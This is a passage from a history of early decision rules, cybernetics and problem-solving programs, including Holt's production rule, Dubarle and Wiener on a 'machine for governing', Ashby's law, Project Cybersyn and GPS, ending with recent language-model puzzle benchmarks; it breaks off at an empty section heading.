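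The same steps with the second set of weights give a workforce of 85, so the manager hires nobody. His 85 workers can make about 482 units in normal hours and will have to make the other 41 in overtime. According to the cost function, refusing the overtime would save about $2,000 this month, but stock would fall to 242 and the factory would still have to make most of those units later. The rule minimises cost over the whole planning period, so a manager who judged it on one month's accounts might well think it wasteful.

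Suppose customers order 560 units instead of 520. The factory then ends the month with 243 units in stock instead of 283. Nobody has to diagnose the forecasting error, because the next calculation already includes the 40-unit shortfall. With the forecasts unchanged, the production rule adds 0.464 × 40, or about 19 units, and the workforce rule adds 0.4 of a worker. The factory makes up a little under half of the shortfall in the first month. Similarly gentle corrections kept the ship that was steered with a delay from swinging.

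Holt (1960) points out in *Forecasting Requirements from the Business Standpoint* that the weights for production fall faster than those for employment. The production weights fall to a tenth of the first month's value by the fourth month, while the employment weights take until the ninth. Production therefore follows short swings in expected sales, while employment follows average expected sales over most of a year. The cost function should lead us to expect this, since changing overtime from month to month costs much less than changing the workforce.

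Errors in short-term forecasts also cost this factory much more than errors about distant months, which the manager has time to correct. Holt suggested that firms should perhaps work on their decision rules before paying for better forecasts, because a crude, cheap forecast might be good enough. He had also noticed that clerks already did much of this work. A clerk looks into a storage bin, checks recent sales, and then orders more parts, making a forecast and a decision without separating them. Each of these orders matters little to a large firm, Holt wrote, but together they "may virtually run the factory".

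### Savings on paper

Holt, Modigliani and Simon's test for the rule was whether it would outperform existing methods after allowing for the cost of working it out. In *Derivation of a Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment*, Holt, Modigliani and Muth (1956) used independent cost estimates and reported a significant improvement on the company's actual performance. But they called the rule's performance "hypothetical". They had compared, on paper, what managers had done with what the rule would have told them to do.

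In 1978, *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule*, published in *Management Science*, the journal that had published the rule, called it "an implementation failure" and found no report of any company using it. The paper went back to the original comparisons from the paint company, the rule's showpiece, and showed that managers could have obtained virtually all of the reported saving by correcting their buffer stock (a reserve against unexpected orders) once, with no monthly calculation. The paper allowed that the rule might still save more in some other factory.

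In a 1974 talk, Gelders had given four practical reasons for the poor take-up. Firms found the costs hard to estimate, especially in quadratic form. The model assumed that all workers were interchangeable. It required every job to be measured in a common unit, although a factory may make hundreds of products. It also assumed that the factory could start and finish production in the same month. By then managers could also buy standard computer packages for Dantzig's linear programming, which did not require quadratic costs and could treat products separately.

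Holt had expected competition to spread the new methods. He knew that executives tend to distrust calculations they can't follow, but thought they would come to accept a forecaster's methods as they accepted an engineer's, because the results worked. Ira Ellis of the chemical company DuPont, commenting on Holt's paper, doubted that the methods would reach the top of a firm, where "much judgment is involved". Holt partly agreed, but thought formal study of lower-level decisions would inform senior managers long before anyone could calculate their decisions for them.

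This work concerned a single factory, but the Air Force had been trying to plan on the scale of the national economy. Klein retells a story from the mathematician Philip Wolfe, who joined Project SCOOP at the Pentagon in 1951 and soon afterwards asked a colleague what he was working on. The colleague said he was "making a detailed model of the American economy". SCOOP's staff wanted to know how the country could mobilise quickly for a war with the Soviet Union. Klein notes that at least one Secretary of Defense saw the irony of using central planning to prepare for a war with the Soviets.

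### Dubarle's machine for governing

On 28 December 1948, the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar. Dubarle asked whether a machine might one day collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. He called it a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, and thought it might make up for the inadequacy of human brains in politics. Wiener (1950) quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

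Dubarle based his argument for its feasibility on two kinds of machine. He took the anti-aircraft predictor as evidence that a machine could forecast under uncertainty, and the chess-playing machines then under discussion as evidence that one could choose a favourable move. He presumably did not know how little Wiener's own predictor had achieved. He reasoned that if politics resembles a game, a state with such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level. It could beat everyone else without open violence by offering them a choice of "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

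Dubarle did not expect this soon. One obstacle was the volume of information. Another was that the rules of human affairs change during play, partly because the players react to the results. Opinion polls had just failed to predict the American election of 1948. Dubarle thought prediction could become stable enough for the machine to work only under one of two conditions, both of which he found appalling. Either the mass of people would have to be ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or they would have to be willing to leave their decisions to a few privileged players for the sake of stability.

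Wiener thought Dubarle had identified a real danger. He worried more that one person or group would use machines for governing to increase their control over everybody else than that such a machine would take control by itself, since it was "far too crude and imperfect" for that. Leaders might not even need the machines if they governed by techniques that were just as narrow and as indifferent to what people could be. In this sense, he believed that both sides in the Cold War were already operating a sort of machine for governing, made up of game theory and the officials who applied it.

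The two men's views were closer than this suggests, because in the future Dubarle feared, a skilled human player also controlled the machine. They differed more over what protected people. Dubarle thought it was the technical difficulty of stable prediction, while Wiener thought it was the variety of human behaviour, which no machine could yet take into account. Wiener warned that machines could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost disappeared. A government could therefore make its machine work better by making its citizens more alike.

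### Eight disturbances and two responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby precisely defined the relation between control and variety, by which he meant the number of distinct possibilities, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety sets a limit on how well any regulator can perform, whether a thermostat or a ministry.

A hypothetical dial has eight positions. Each morning a disturbance sets it to one of them, and an operator can either leave it alone or pull a lever that swaps position 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and 7 with 8. She wants the dial to finish in the same position every day.

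| Disturbance sets dial to | Result if she leaves it | Result if she pulls the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 |

At best, she can limit the dial to four results. For example, if she pulls the lever whenever the dial shows an even number, it will always finish at 1, 3, 5 or 7. No other rule for pulling the lever does better, because each result can come from at most two disturbances, one for each response, so eight disturbances leave at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 results. To hold the dial at a single position, she would need eight responses. Ashby summarized this by saying that only variety can destroy variety.

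The division works only if a given response leads to a different result for each disturbance. This condition does not hold for many useful devices. A thick wall keeps out most of the weather without responding to it, and a buffer stock absorbs good and bad orders alike. The 1978 appraisal found roughly this at the paint company, where a better buffer could have achieved nearly as much as a monthly calculation.

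The law makes it hard for a government to run hundreds of factories from the capital, because officials there can't have a separate response for everything that might go wrong on every production line. They can leave most problems to people in the factories, who have many more responses available. They can also arrange to hear only about the problems that matter. Or they can forbid most of the actions that would need a response, which also satisfies the law and is what Wiener feared.

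### Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had run an operational research group in the steel industry, built his theory of organisations on Ashby's law. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at CORFO, Chile's state development corporation, wrote to ask him for help. Salvador Allende had become president in November 1970 at the head of a socialist coalition, and his government was rapidly taking over large firms, which left CORFO with far more factories than experienced managers to run them. Beer arrived in Santiago in November 1971. Much of what historians know about the resulting project, Cybersyn, comes from Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), which draws on archives and on interviews with people who worked on the project.

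Beer thought any organisation needed five functions to survive. The first was the operating units, such as factories. The second kept them from getting in one another's way, the third managed them as a whole from day to day, the fourth looked outwards and ahead, and the fifth settled questions of policy and identity. Beer liked to tell how he had drawn these for Allende on a sheet of paper and, on reaching the fifth, was about to say it was the president when Allende said, "At last, the people."

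The design had four parts. The first linked factories with Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages over telephone-style lines. Chile had few computers, and the project could count on only one mainframe at a time, so it could not put a computer in each factory. Engineers drew a flow chart of each plant and chose a few figures to track, such as raw material stocks, output and the proportion of workers absent. The plants were to send these figures in every day.

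Beer wanted ratios that officials could compare across industries as different as cement and textiles. Suppose a plant makes 600 tonnes a month. It could make 800 with its present equipment if everything went well, and 1,000 if a bottleneck were removed. Its productivity is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. Its latency, Beer's term for how much of its potential the plant can currently reach, is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.80. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.60. Low productivity points to a problem with how the plant is run, and low latency points to a case for investment.

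The second part was a program called Cyberstride, which checked each new reading against the plant's history. It used a statistical method that two British forecasters, Jeff Harrison and Colin Stevens, had recently published. For every reading, the program estimated the probability of each of four explanations: ordinary random variation, a one-off blip, a jump to a new level, or the start of a trend. Unlike Wiener's predictor, Cyberstride revised its estimates with each reading, so it could detect a change in the pattern as well as a departure from it.

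An alert went first to the factory concerned, whose managers had an agreed time to fix the problem, depending on its type. If the figures had not recovered by then, the alert went up to the committee for that industry, and eventually to CORFO. Officials at the top would therefore see only the problems that people below had failed to solve. In Ashby's terms, this filtered the variety reaching the capital and left most of the responses to the factories.

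The third part was an economic simulator, CHECO, written in a programming language from Jay Forrester's group at MIT. Officials were meant to use it to test policies before adopting them. The fourth was the operations room, which has since become the project's best-known image. A team under the German designer Gui Bonsiepe built a six-sided room with seven swivel chairs and screens on the walls. People changed the display by pressing large buttons in the armrests. The screens showed slides that designers had drawn by hand, although the room looked like a computer centre.

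### What was running

A temporary version of Cyberstride was producing results by March 1972, four months after Beer's first visit. By May 1973, according to Medina, the system included about a quarter of the nationalised industries to some degree, and these accounted for about half of the sector's revenue. An included plant might have a telex link or a flow chart without anyone using the results to make decisions. The team finished a prototype of the operations room around the end of 1972, but nobody ever used it to run the economy, and the simulator remained an experiment.

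The telex network proved useful first, in a way Beer had not planned. In October 1972, truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. Chile is a very long country that depends on roads to move goods, so the strike threatened supplies of food, fuel and raw materials everywhere. Flores proposed using the network to manage the crisis. Staff at a command centre in Santiago received reports of shortages, blocked and open roads, and available trucks, and telexed instructions back. Medina puts the traffic at about 2,000 messages a day.

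Participants later credited the network with helping the government get through the strike. Officials could use it to find out within hours which factory had run short of something and where the nearest truck was. This was feedback in Wiener's sense, but people did the work that Beer had meant the software to do. Cyberstride's forecasts and the operations room contributed little.

The network's effect is harder to judge, because the evidence comes largely from people who had worked on it or relied on it. Workers also kept factories open and organised their own transport and distribution, and the strike ended in early November only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The telexes probably helped the government hold out until a political bargain settled the dispute.

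They could do much less about Chile's other troubles, which included rising inflation, shortages, a bitterly divided congress and an American government working to bring Allende down. These were not production errors that a factory could correct within an agreed time. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died in the presidential palace. The new regime imprisoned Flores and abandoned the project, and soldiers dismantled the operations room.

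### Workers or the centre

The public heard about Cybersyn in January 1973, when the British newspaper *The Observer* reported it under the headline "Chile run by computer". Opposition magazines in Chile ran similar stories, and critics in Britain, some of them on the left, asked whether Beer had built a tool for central control. Beer had hoped it would do roughly the opposite. He said Allende had told him that the system must decentralise, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy.

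Beer's best argument was that his design alerted the factory first and gave it time to act, whereas a ministry that receives every figure from every plant can interfere in anything. He also thought autonomy was a practical necessity, since Ashby's law showed that the centre could not manage the detail. He said workers understood their own plants better than any outside expert, and he wanted them to help draw the flow charts and eventually to use operations rooms of their own.

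Medina found that little of this happened. The engineers who modelled the factories usually worked with managers and technical staff, and few workers took part in the project or knew of it. She also argues that the safeguards depended on how people agreed to use the system, not on the equipment. A different government could have kept the telex lines and the software, shortened the time allowed before an alert went up, and used the system to supervise every plant in the country.

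Evgeny Morozov's podcast history *The Santiago Boys* (2023) gives more weight to a different struggle over power. It places Cybersyn in the context of Chile's dependence on foreign technology companies, above all International Telephone and Telegraph, the American firm that controlled the country's telephone company and had plotted to keep Allende out of office. In this view, a communications network under Chilean control was worth having regardless of who ran it within Chile. This helps explain why the government wanted the project, but independence from an American company would not by itself have given textile workers a say in what the government measured.

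Ashby's law concerns the number of responses available, not who chooses the goal, so it can't settle the argument between Beer and his critics. A factory can be completely free to choose how to bring its output back to normal while officials elsewhere decide what "normal" means, which figures count and how long the factory may take. Cybersyn largely left the choice of response to the factories and the setting of these standards to engineers and the state. Given that division, and how few workers were involved, the centre gained more from the system than the workers did. The gain was small, since most of the system never came into regular use, and the part that did was a telex network that needed no cybernetic theory to operate. But the October strike bears out Wiener's answer to Dubarle, because what mattered was who had the machines and how they chose to use them.

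## How the General Problem Solver worked and what it solved

A ship's steering engine can only turn the rudder, and it has one number to correct. Someone proving a theorem or planning a journey has to choose among many actions and put them in a workable order, often with no single number to measure how much remains to be done. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their programs for problems like these.

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. In the notation used here, ¬ means "not", & means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "implies". One of the theorems is (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*, which means that if a statement implies its own denial, it is false. The proof starts from an axiom, (*A* ∨ *A*) → *A*. Substituting ¬*p* for *A* gives (¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*. In *Principia*, *p*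 → *q* is shorthand for ¬*p* ∨ *q*, so replacing ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* with *p* → ¬*p* gives the theorem.

Each step is easy to check, but finding the right steps among the many possible ones is hard. The program searched mostly by working backwards from the theorem to axioms that resembled it. In *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two. About half of these proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. A program that generated every possible proof in turn would have taken far too long to reach most of them.

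The Logic Theorist's methods applied only to logic, and students given similar problems worked differently. Newell and Simon recorded students thinking aloud. The students tended to compare the expression they had with the one they wanted, name something that was wrong, and look for a rule that would fix it. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis, and GPS is a program for doing it.

### Three kinds of goal

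In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon illustrate the method with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance. His car changes distance, but it won't start without a new battery. A garage has batteries and can fit one, and he can telephone the garage to ask. At each step he names an obstacle and then something that removes obstacles of that kind.

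GPS works with objects, such as logical expressions or arrangements of pieces in a puzzle, and operators, the permitted moves that turn one object into another. It always works on one of three types of goal, as Newell (1963) explains in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*.

To *transform* object *A* into object *B*, GPS compares the two part by part. If they are identical, it is finished. Otherwise, it sets up a subgoal to reduce the difference it found. When that produces a changed object, GPS sets up another subgoal to transform that object into *B*.

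To *reduce* a difference, GPS looks it up in a table of connections, which lists the operators that may remove each kind of difference. It skips any operator it has already tried for this goal and any that fails a quick check of whether it could apply. Then it sets up a subgoal to apply the next operator on the list.

To *apply* an operator, GPS matches the object against the operator's condition, a pattern showing what the operator can act on. If the object fits, GPS produces a new object. If it doesn't, GPS sets up a subgoal to reduce the difference between the object and the condition, then tries the operator again.

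In outline:

```
solve(transform A into B):
    if A and B match: succeed
    D  = difference found between A and B
    A2 = solve(reduce D on A)
    return solve(transform A2 into B)

solve(reduce D on A):
    for each untried operator listed against D:
        if it passes the quick checks:
            A2 = solve(apply operator to A)
            if that worked: return A2
    fail

solve(apply operator to A):
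    if A fits the operator's condition: return the new object
    D  = difference between A and the condition
    A2 = solve(reduce D on A)
    return solve(apply operator to A2)

before working on any new subgoal:
    reject it if its difference is no easier than the one above it
    reuse the earlier result if the same goal is already in memory
    stop if the goals are nested too deep or time has run out
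```

The last block prevents the subgoals from multiplying without end. People give GPS a ranking of differences by difficulty, and it compares each new "reduce" goal with the goals it is meant to serve. If reducing an easier difference would first require reducing a harder one, GPS drops the attempt and tries another operator.

GPS follows this procedure exactly, but the procedure relies on heuristics, so GPS can miss a solution that exists. The table of connections lists operators that often help, and the ranking may rule out the only route to the answer.

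### A problem solved in ten goals

GPS's best-known problems were logic exercises that the sociologist O. K. Moore had used in his research. Students received twelve rules and had to use them to turn one string of symbols into another, without needing to know what the symbols meant. The rules that matter here are listed below. Rules 5, 6 and 7 also work in reverse.

| Rule | What it changes |
|---|---|
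| 1 | *A* & *B* becomes *B* & *A*; *A* ∨ *B* becomes *B* ∨ *A* |
| 2 | *A* → *B* becomes ¬*B* → ¬*A* |
| 5 | *A* ∨ *B* becomes ¬(¬*A* & ¬*B*) |
| 6 | *A* → *B* becomes ¬*A* ∨ *B* |
| 7 | (*A* ∨ *B*) & (*A* ∨ *C*) becomes *A* ∨ (*B* & *C*) |
| 8 | *A* & *B* becomes *A* alone, or *B* alone |
| 12 | *A* → *B* and *B* → *C* together give *A* → *C* |

Newell's guide follows GPS as it turns *R* & (¬*P* → *Q*) into (*Q* ∨ *P*) & *R*.

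| Goal | What GPS did |
|---|---|
| 1. Transform *R* & (¬*P* → *Q*) into (*Q* ∨ *P*) & *R* | Found the letters in the wrong order: *R* is on the left and should be on the right |
| 2. Reduce the difference in order | Looked up "order" in the table and found rule 1 |
| 3. Apply rule 1 | Produced (¬*P* → *Q*) & *R* |
| 4. Transform this into (*Q* ∨ *P*) & *R* | Found → instead of ∨ in the left part |
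| 5. Reduce the difference in connective | Looked up "connective" and found rule 6 |
| 6. Apply rule 6 to the left part | Produced (*P* ∨ *Q*) & *R* |
| 7. Transform this into (*Q* ∨ *P*) & *R* | Found *P* and *Q* in the wrong order |
| 8. Reduce the difference in order | Found rule 1 again |
| 9. Apply rule 1 to the left part | Produced (*Q* ∨ *P*) & *R* |
| 10. Transform this into (*Q* ∨ *P*) & *R* | Found no difference |

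Rule 1 has two versions, one for "or" and one for "and". At goal 2, GPS considered the "or" version first and rejected it because the main connective of the expression was "and". At goal 5, GPS had an earlier difference to compare with for the first time. It ranked a wrong connective in one part as an easier difference than a wrong order in the whole expression, so it continued. Rule 6 strictly gives ¬¬*P* ∨ *Q*, but GPS cancels double negatives automatically, leaving *P* ∨ *Q*.

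In this run every operator worked on the first attempt. The online reference article *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a longer trace of the same problem from *Human Problem Solving*, which takes 16 goals and includes a mistake. GPS first tried to change the connective with rule 5, which applies only to expressions that already contain ∨. The expression contained →, so GPS would have had to change the connective before it could apply the rule. It rejected this subgoal as no easier than the goal above it and went on to rule 6.

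Anyone who knows the rules could do this exercise in three lines. GPS added a record of why it took each step, which Newell and Simon could compare with what a person said.

### A student and a program both get stuck

In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon printed a trace of GPS working on a harder exercise and compared it with an engineering student's recorded words. The task was to turn (*R* → ¬*P*) & (¬*R* → *Q*) into ¬(¬*Q* & *P*).

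The letter *R* appears in the starting expression but not in the target, so GPS set up a goal to remove it. Rule 8 can remove letters by discarding half of an expression. GPS applied it and got *R* → ¬*P*, which has no *Q*. It rejected the goal of adding a *Q* and took the other half instead. This gave ¬*R* → *Q*, which has no *P*, and GPS rejected that line as well.

Next it tried rule 7, which merges two copies of a letter into one. Rule 7 needs ∨ in both halves, so GPS used rule 6 on the left half and then on the right:

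(¬*R* ∨ ¬*P*) & (¬*R* → *Q*)

(¬*R* ∨ ¬*P*) & (*R* ∨ *Q*)

Rule 7 still didn't fit, because one half now had ¬*R* and the other had *R*. GPS looked for a rule that would change the sign of *R* in the right half and found that rule 6 would do so in reverse. Applying it turned *R* ∨ *Q* back into ¬*R* → *Q* and restored the whole expression from two steps earlier, which the trace lists under a new name. To use rule 7, GPS again needed to change the right-hand connective to ∨. It rejected this nineteenth goal, went back through the goals above it, and found nothing more to try on that branch.

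The student also began with rule 8, but dropped it when he saw he would lose either the *Q* or the *P*. He then used rule 6 on both halves to get rid of the two arrows, planning to apply rule 7 next. When he saw that one *R* had the wrong sign, he decided he should have used rule 6 on the left half only, and asked the experimenter to write that down instead. Then he found that he could not apply rule 7 because of the remaining arrow, looked through the rules for another way to change the sign, and said he was lost.

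So the student and GPS tried the same rules for much the same reasons and reached the same dead end. Newell and Simon also described three differences. The student considered both halves of rule 8 in one sentence, while GPS worked through them one after the other. He also changed both arrows in a single step. The third difference was harder for them to explain away. Both the student and GPS chose rule 6 to change the sign, but the student went back and corrected his earlier move, while GPS applied the rule again in the other direction. Nothing in the program corresponded to revising a past decision. Newell and Simon suggested that the student had noticed he was about to undo his own work.

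A solution does exist. Rule 8 gives both halves separately, and rule 2 turns *R* → ¬*P* into *P* → ¬*R*. Rule 12 combines this with ¬*R* → *Q* to give *P* → *Q*, which rules 6, 5 and 1 turn into ¬(¬*Q* & *P*). The solution begins with the move that GPS and the student had both abandoned. Each half looks further from the target than the original expression does, because it lacks one of the target's letters, and the move helps only if both halves are kept and combined.

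The comparison is limited evidence about human thought because it covers only a few minutes of one student's work. Only a handful of the twelve rules were useful for this expression, so two solvers might choose the same ones without thinking alike. Newell and Simon had also built GPS from recordings of this kind, and they kept adjusting it. Newell's guide mentions several versions of the routine that compares expressions, "reflecting attempts to fit GPS to different protocols". A program that its designers can adjust for each person will fit people better than one they must fix in advance. The comparison was still an unusually demanding test for psychology at the time, because the theory had to produce the next step and observers could see when it was wrong.

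Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, writes that Newell and Simon's approach dominated the study of problem solving for more than three decades, then lost its influence on research into complex thinking in the early 1990s. Psychologists stopped working out a person's strategy from their spoken words, a method Ohlsson counts among Newell and Simon's most innovative practices.

### What was general about it

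The "general" in GPS's name referred to how the program was divided. Its core contained the goals and methods described above and made no reference to logic or any other subject. For each subject, a programmer wrote a separate "task environment", including the operators, the differences and the table of connections. Newell's guide gives the approximate amount of memory each part used on an IBM computer in 1963.

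| Part | Words of memory |
|---|---|
| Core | 4,700 |
| Logic task environment | 2,100 |
| Missionaries and cannibals task environment | 900 |
| Input, output and monitoring | 1,100 |
| Programming language and additions to it | 7,200 |
| Working space | 16,000 |

The same 4,700-word core served two quite different subjects, which is a real kind of generality. But the knowledge needed for logic alone was nearly half the size of the core. Working memory was also tight. Each goal took 100 to 150 words, so the working space could hold at most 107 to 160 goals. GPS moved old goals to auxiliary storage when space ran short.

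The 1963 version had a complete task environment for only these two subjects. Newell wrote that adding another "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". He illustrated this by going through what trigonometry would need, using the logic environment as a checklist. The checklist had 18 entries, including a list of operators, the ranking of differences, a routine for comparing two objects and another for converting the input into the program's internal form.

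Some of these were quick to write, but others ran into limits in the core of GPS. GPS could use a rule such as *A* × (*B* + *C*) = *A* × *B* + *A* × *C*, in which the number of terms is fixed. It could not use the general version for a sum of any length, which a schoolchild applies without noticing that it is a different rule. Newell set this problem aside in his illustration and used only sums of two terms.

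The reference article *General Problem Solver* lists chess among the problems GPS could be applied to. However, the 1963 guide does not cover chess, and chess is not among the tasks in the fullest test of the program's generality, which George Ernst and Newell published in 1969.

### Eleven tasks

Ernst and Newell's *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969) describes a later version applied to eleven tasks. For each task, people had to describe the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves, and decide which differences mattered and how to rank them.

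| Task | What people had to describe |
|---|---|
| Get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river | The two banks, the boat, the possible boatloads, the rule about who may outnumber whom |
| Find simple integrals | Standard integrals and rules for rewriting expressions |
| Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another | The disks and pegs, and the ban on putting a larger disk on a smaller one |
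| Prove a theorem in predicate logic | The theorem as a set of clauses, and a rule of inference called resolution |
| Get a father and two sons across a river | Their weights and the limit on the boat |
| Let a monkey reach some bananas | Places in the room, and actions such as walking, pushing a box and climbing on it |
| Make three coins match in exactly three moves | The coins, the number of moves used, and the rule that a move turns over two coins |
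| Parse a sentence | The words' parts of speech and a small grammar |
| Cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges once | The land areas and the bridges between them |
| Measure two gallons with a five-gallon and an eight-gallon jug | Filling, emptying and pouring |
| Continue a series of letters | The alphabet and relations such as "same letter" and "next letter" |

GPS could not solve the bridge problem because no route crosses each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, as Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. A person who tries a few routes may start to suspect this and look for a proof. GPS had no type of goal for seeking a proof, so it could only keep trying routes until it ran out of them or hit a limit.

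The Tower of Hanoi shows how much the human preparation could contribute. In the three-disk version, the disks start on peg 1 and have to go to peg 3. If the ranking puts the largest disk first, GPS sets the goal of moving that disk to peg 3. Two smaller disks are on top of it, so GPS has to move them to peg 2. The larger of those two also has a disk on top, which must first go to peg 3. That is the correct opening move, and the same reasoning gives the other six without error, but the person who chose this ranking already understood how the puzzle works. If the ranking puts the smallest disk first, GPS will immediately move it to peg 3 and count this as progress. The move happens to be right, but GPS then tries to keep the disk there, although the solution requires moving it repeatedly.

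Ernst and Newell wanted GPS to handle a wider range of problems without making its methods stronger, but they found the range of problems hard to separate from the strength of the methods. Every method needs certain information. To choose an operator, for example, GPS must be able to determine what the operator would change. In the 1963 version, a programmer wrote the river crossings as program code because they did not fit the patterns used for logic. GPS could run this code but could not examine it. For GPS to do more of the work itself, people had to express the moves in a form that its methods could read, and the same form had to suit integrals, jugs and sentences. Each extension of that form complicated matching and comparison.

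The other drawback was weak performance. GPS solved only small problems, and specialised programs did far better on some of them. James Slagle's SAINT, a program for symbolic integration that he completed at MIT in 1961, solved 84 of 86 problems, many of them from university calculus examinations. GPS solved two simple integrals, though it was never meant to be a practical tool for integration. The comparison suggests that a manager with a scheduling problem would have had to choose between a program that accepted many kinds of problem and one that was good at scheduling.

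### When the right move looks wrong

The river puzzle shows what happens when progress towards a goal is uneven. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and somebody has to row it back each time. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. In the table, M is a missionary and C a cannibal.

| Crossing | Who crosses | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
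|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC over | MMMC | CC |
| 2 | C back | MMMCC | C |
| 3 | CC over | MMM | CCC |
| 4 | C back | MMMC | CC |
| 5 | MM over | MC | MMCC |
| 6 | MC back | MMCC | MC |
| 7 | MM over | CC | MMMC |
| 8 | C back | CCC | MMM |
| 9 | CC over | C | MMMCC |
| 10 | C back | CC | MMMC |
| 11 | CC over | nobody | MMMCCC |

After the fifth crossing, four people are on the far bank. The only safe move that doesn't undo the last one is to send one missionary and one cannibal back. A lone missionary returning would leave one missionary with two cannibals, and a lone cannibal returning would put two cannibals with the one missionary on the near bank. A solver that refused to bring back more than one person would never get past this point. One that checked after every round trip would count two people across after both the fourth and sixth crossings. In *An Analysis of Behavior in the Hobbits-Orcs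 Problem* (1974), John Thomas found that people also had particular trouble at this point in the same puzzle with different characters.

GPS could solve this puzzle, unlike a steering engine that reduces its error at every moment, because GPS can bring people back to serve another goal. Sending two more people over requires the boat on the near bank, so GPS can treat the boat being on the far bank as a difference to reduce. It then tries the possible crews until it finds a safe one. The ranking is little help in choosing a crew, so at this point GPS is mostly searching.

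The 1963 version could also imitate the way people lost track. In the logic exercises, every result stayed on the blackboard, but subjects in the river puzzle moved physical pieces and usually remembered only the starting position, the current one and the one just before. Newell therefore wrote a routine that gave GPS only the current position. He had also noticed that people tended to check the left bank and the bank the boat was heading for. When the boat is heading left, these are the same bank, and a massacre on the right can go unnoticed. GPS could check only those banks too and make the same mistake.

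The puzzle's difficulty depends heavily on how it is described. Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, began with a description that gives each person a name and a location. With six named people and a boat, each on one bank or the other, there are 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. But which missionary is where makes no difference, so the description can give only the number of missionaries and cannibals on the near bank and the position of the boat. That leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 arrangements. Only 16 of these are both safe and reachable, few enough to draw on a sheet of paper and solve by eye.

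Amarel took the puzzle through five such changes of formulation, each of which made it easier to solve. He treated it as a small case of transport scheduling and put planning a military operation in the same class of problem. He wanted to know whether a machine could find a better description of a problem by itself. GPS could not, because it searched only within the description people gave it. A person therefore had to choose the description for each new task, the step that Amarel thought could make the most difference. Later critics emphasized this limitation and also objected more broadly to writing judgement as rules.

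### What came after GPS

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute adapted means-ends analysis to plan the movements of a robot, Shakey, and described the result in *STRIPS* (1971). They wrote each action as three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts the action makes false, and the facts it makes true. For example, before the robot can push a box from the door to the window, both must be at the door. Afterwards, neither is at the door and both are at the window. If the goal is to have the box at the window, STRIPS can find the pushing action by looking for one that makes this fact true. If the robot is somewhere else, getting to the door becomes a subgoal. Because the program could get the same information from these lists, people no longer had to write a table of connections. Many later planning programs have used similar descriptions of actions.

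Newell took up the project again in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Their program Soar, which they described in *Soar: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (1987), treats every task as a search from a starting state to a goal, as GPS did. When no rule settles what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to work out the answer. Unlike GPS, which kept nothing from one problem to speed up the next, Soar then stores the answer as a new rule so it can act at once when the same situation comes up again.

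Researchers have since used the same puzzles to test language models, which work from a written description and receive no table of connections. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and found that accuracy fell to zero on large enough puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a close relative of missionaries and cannibals that takes 11. Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as co-author. He pointed out that some of the larger river puzzles had no solution, and that the longest Hanoi answers would not fit within the models' output limits. He later called his reply a joke and admitted that it contained errors, but he was right about the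 impossible puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests with only solvable river puzzles. Models solved some with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but still failed at Hanoi with about eight disks. The Apple paper's river results are therefore poor evidence of a general limit. Its Hanoi results held up better for the models of that time, though newer models have since overtaken those on most other tests. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had completed a 20-disk Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. The system prompted a model for one move at a time and chose among several answers by vote, and the researchers had supplied the strategy in advance.

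## What Simon and Newell promised managers and commanders

Simon came to problem-solving programs from the study of organisations. According to *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an online guide to his work, he once explained his range of interests to a student by saying he was a monomaniac about decision-making. Logic exercises and river-crossing puzzles interested him because he thought people solved them much as they ran a business, by searching through a few possibilities with limited knowledge and stopping when they found one that was good enough.

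### Good enough

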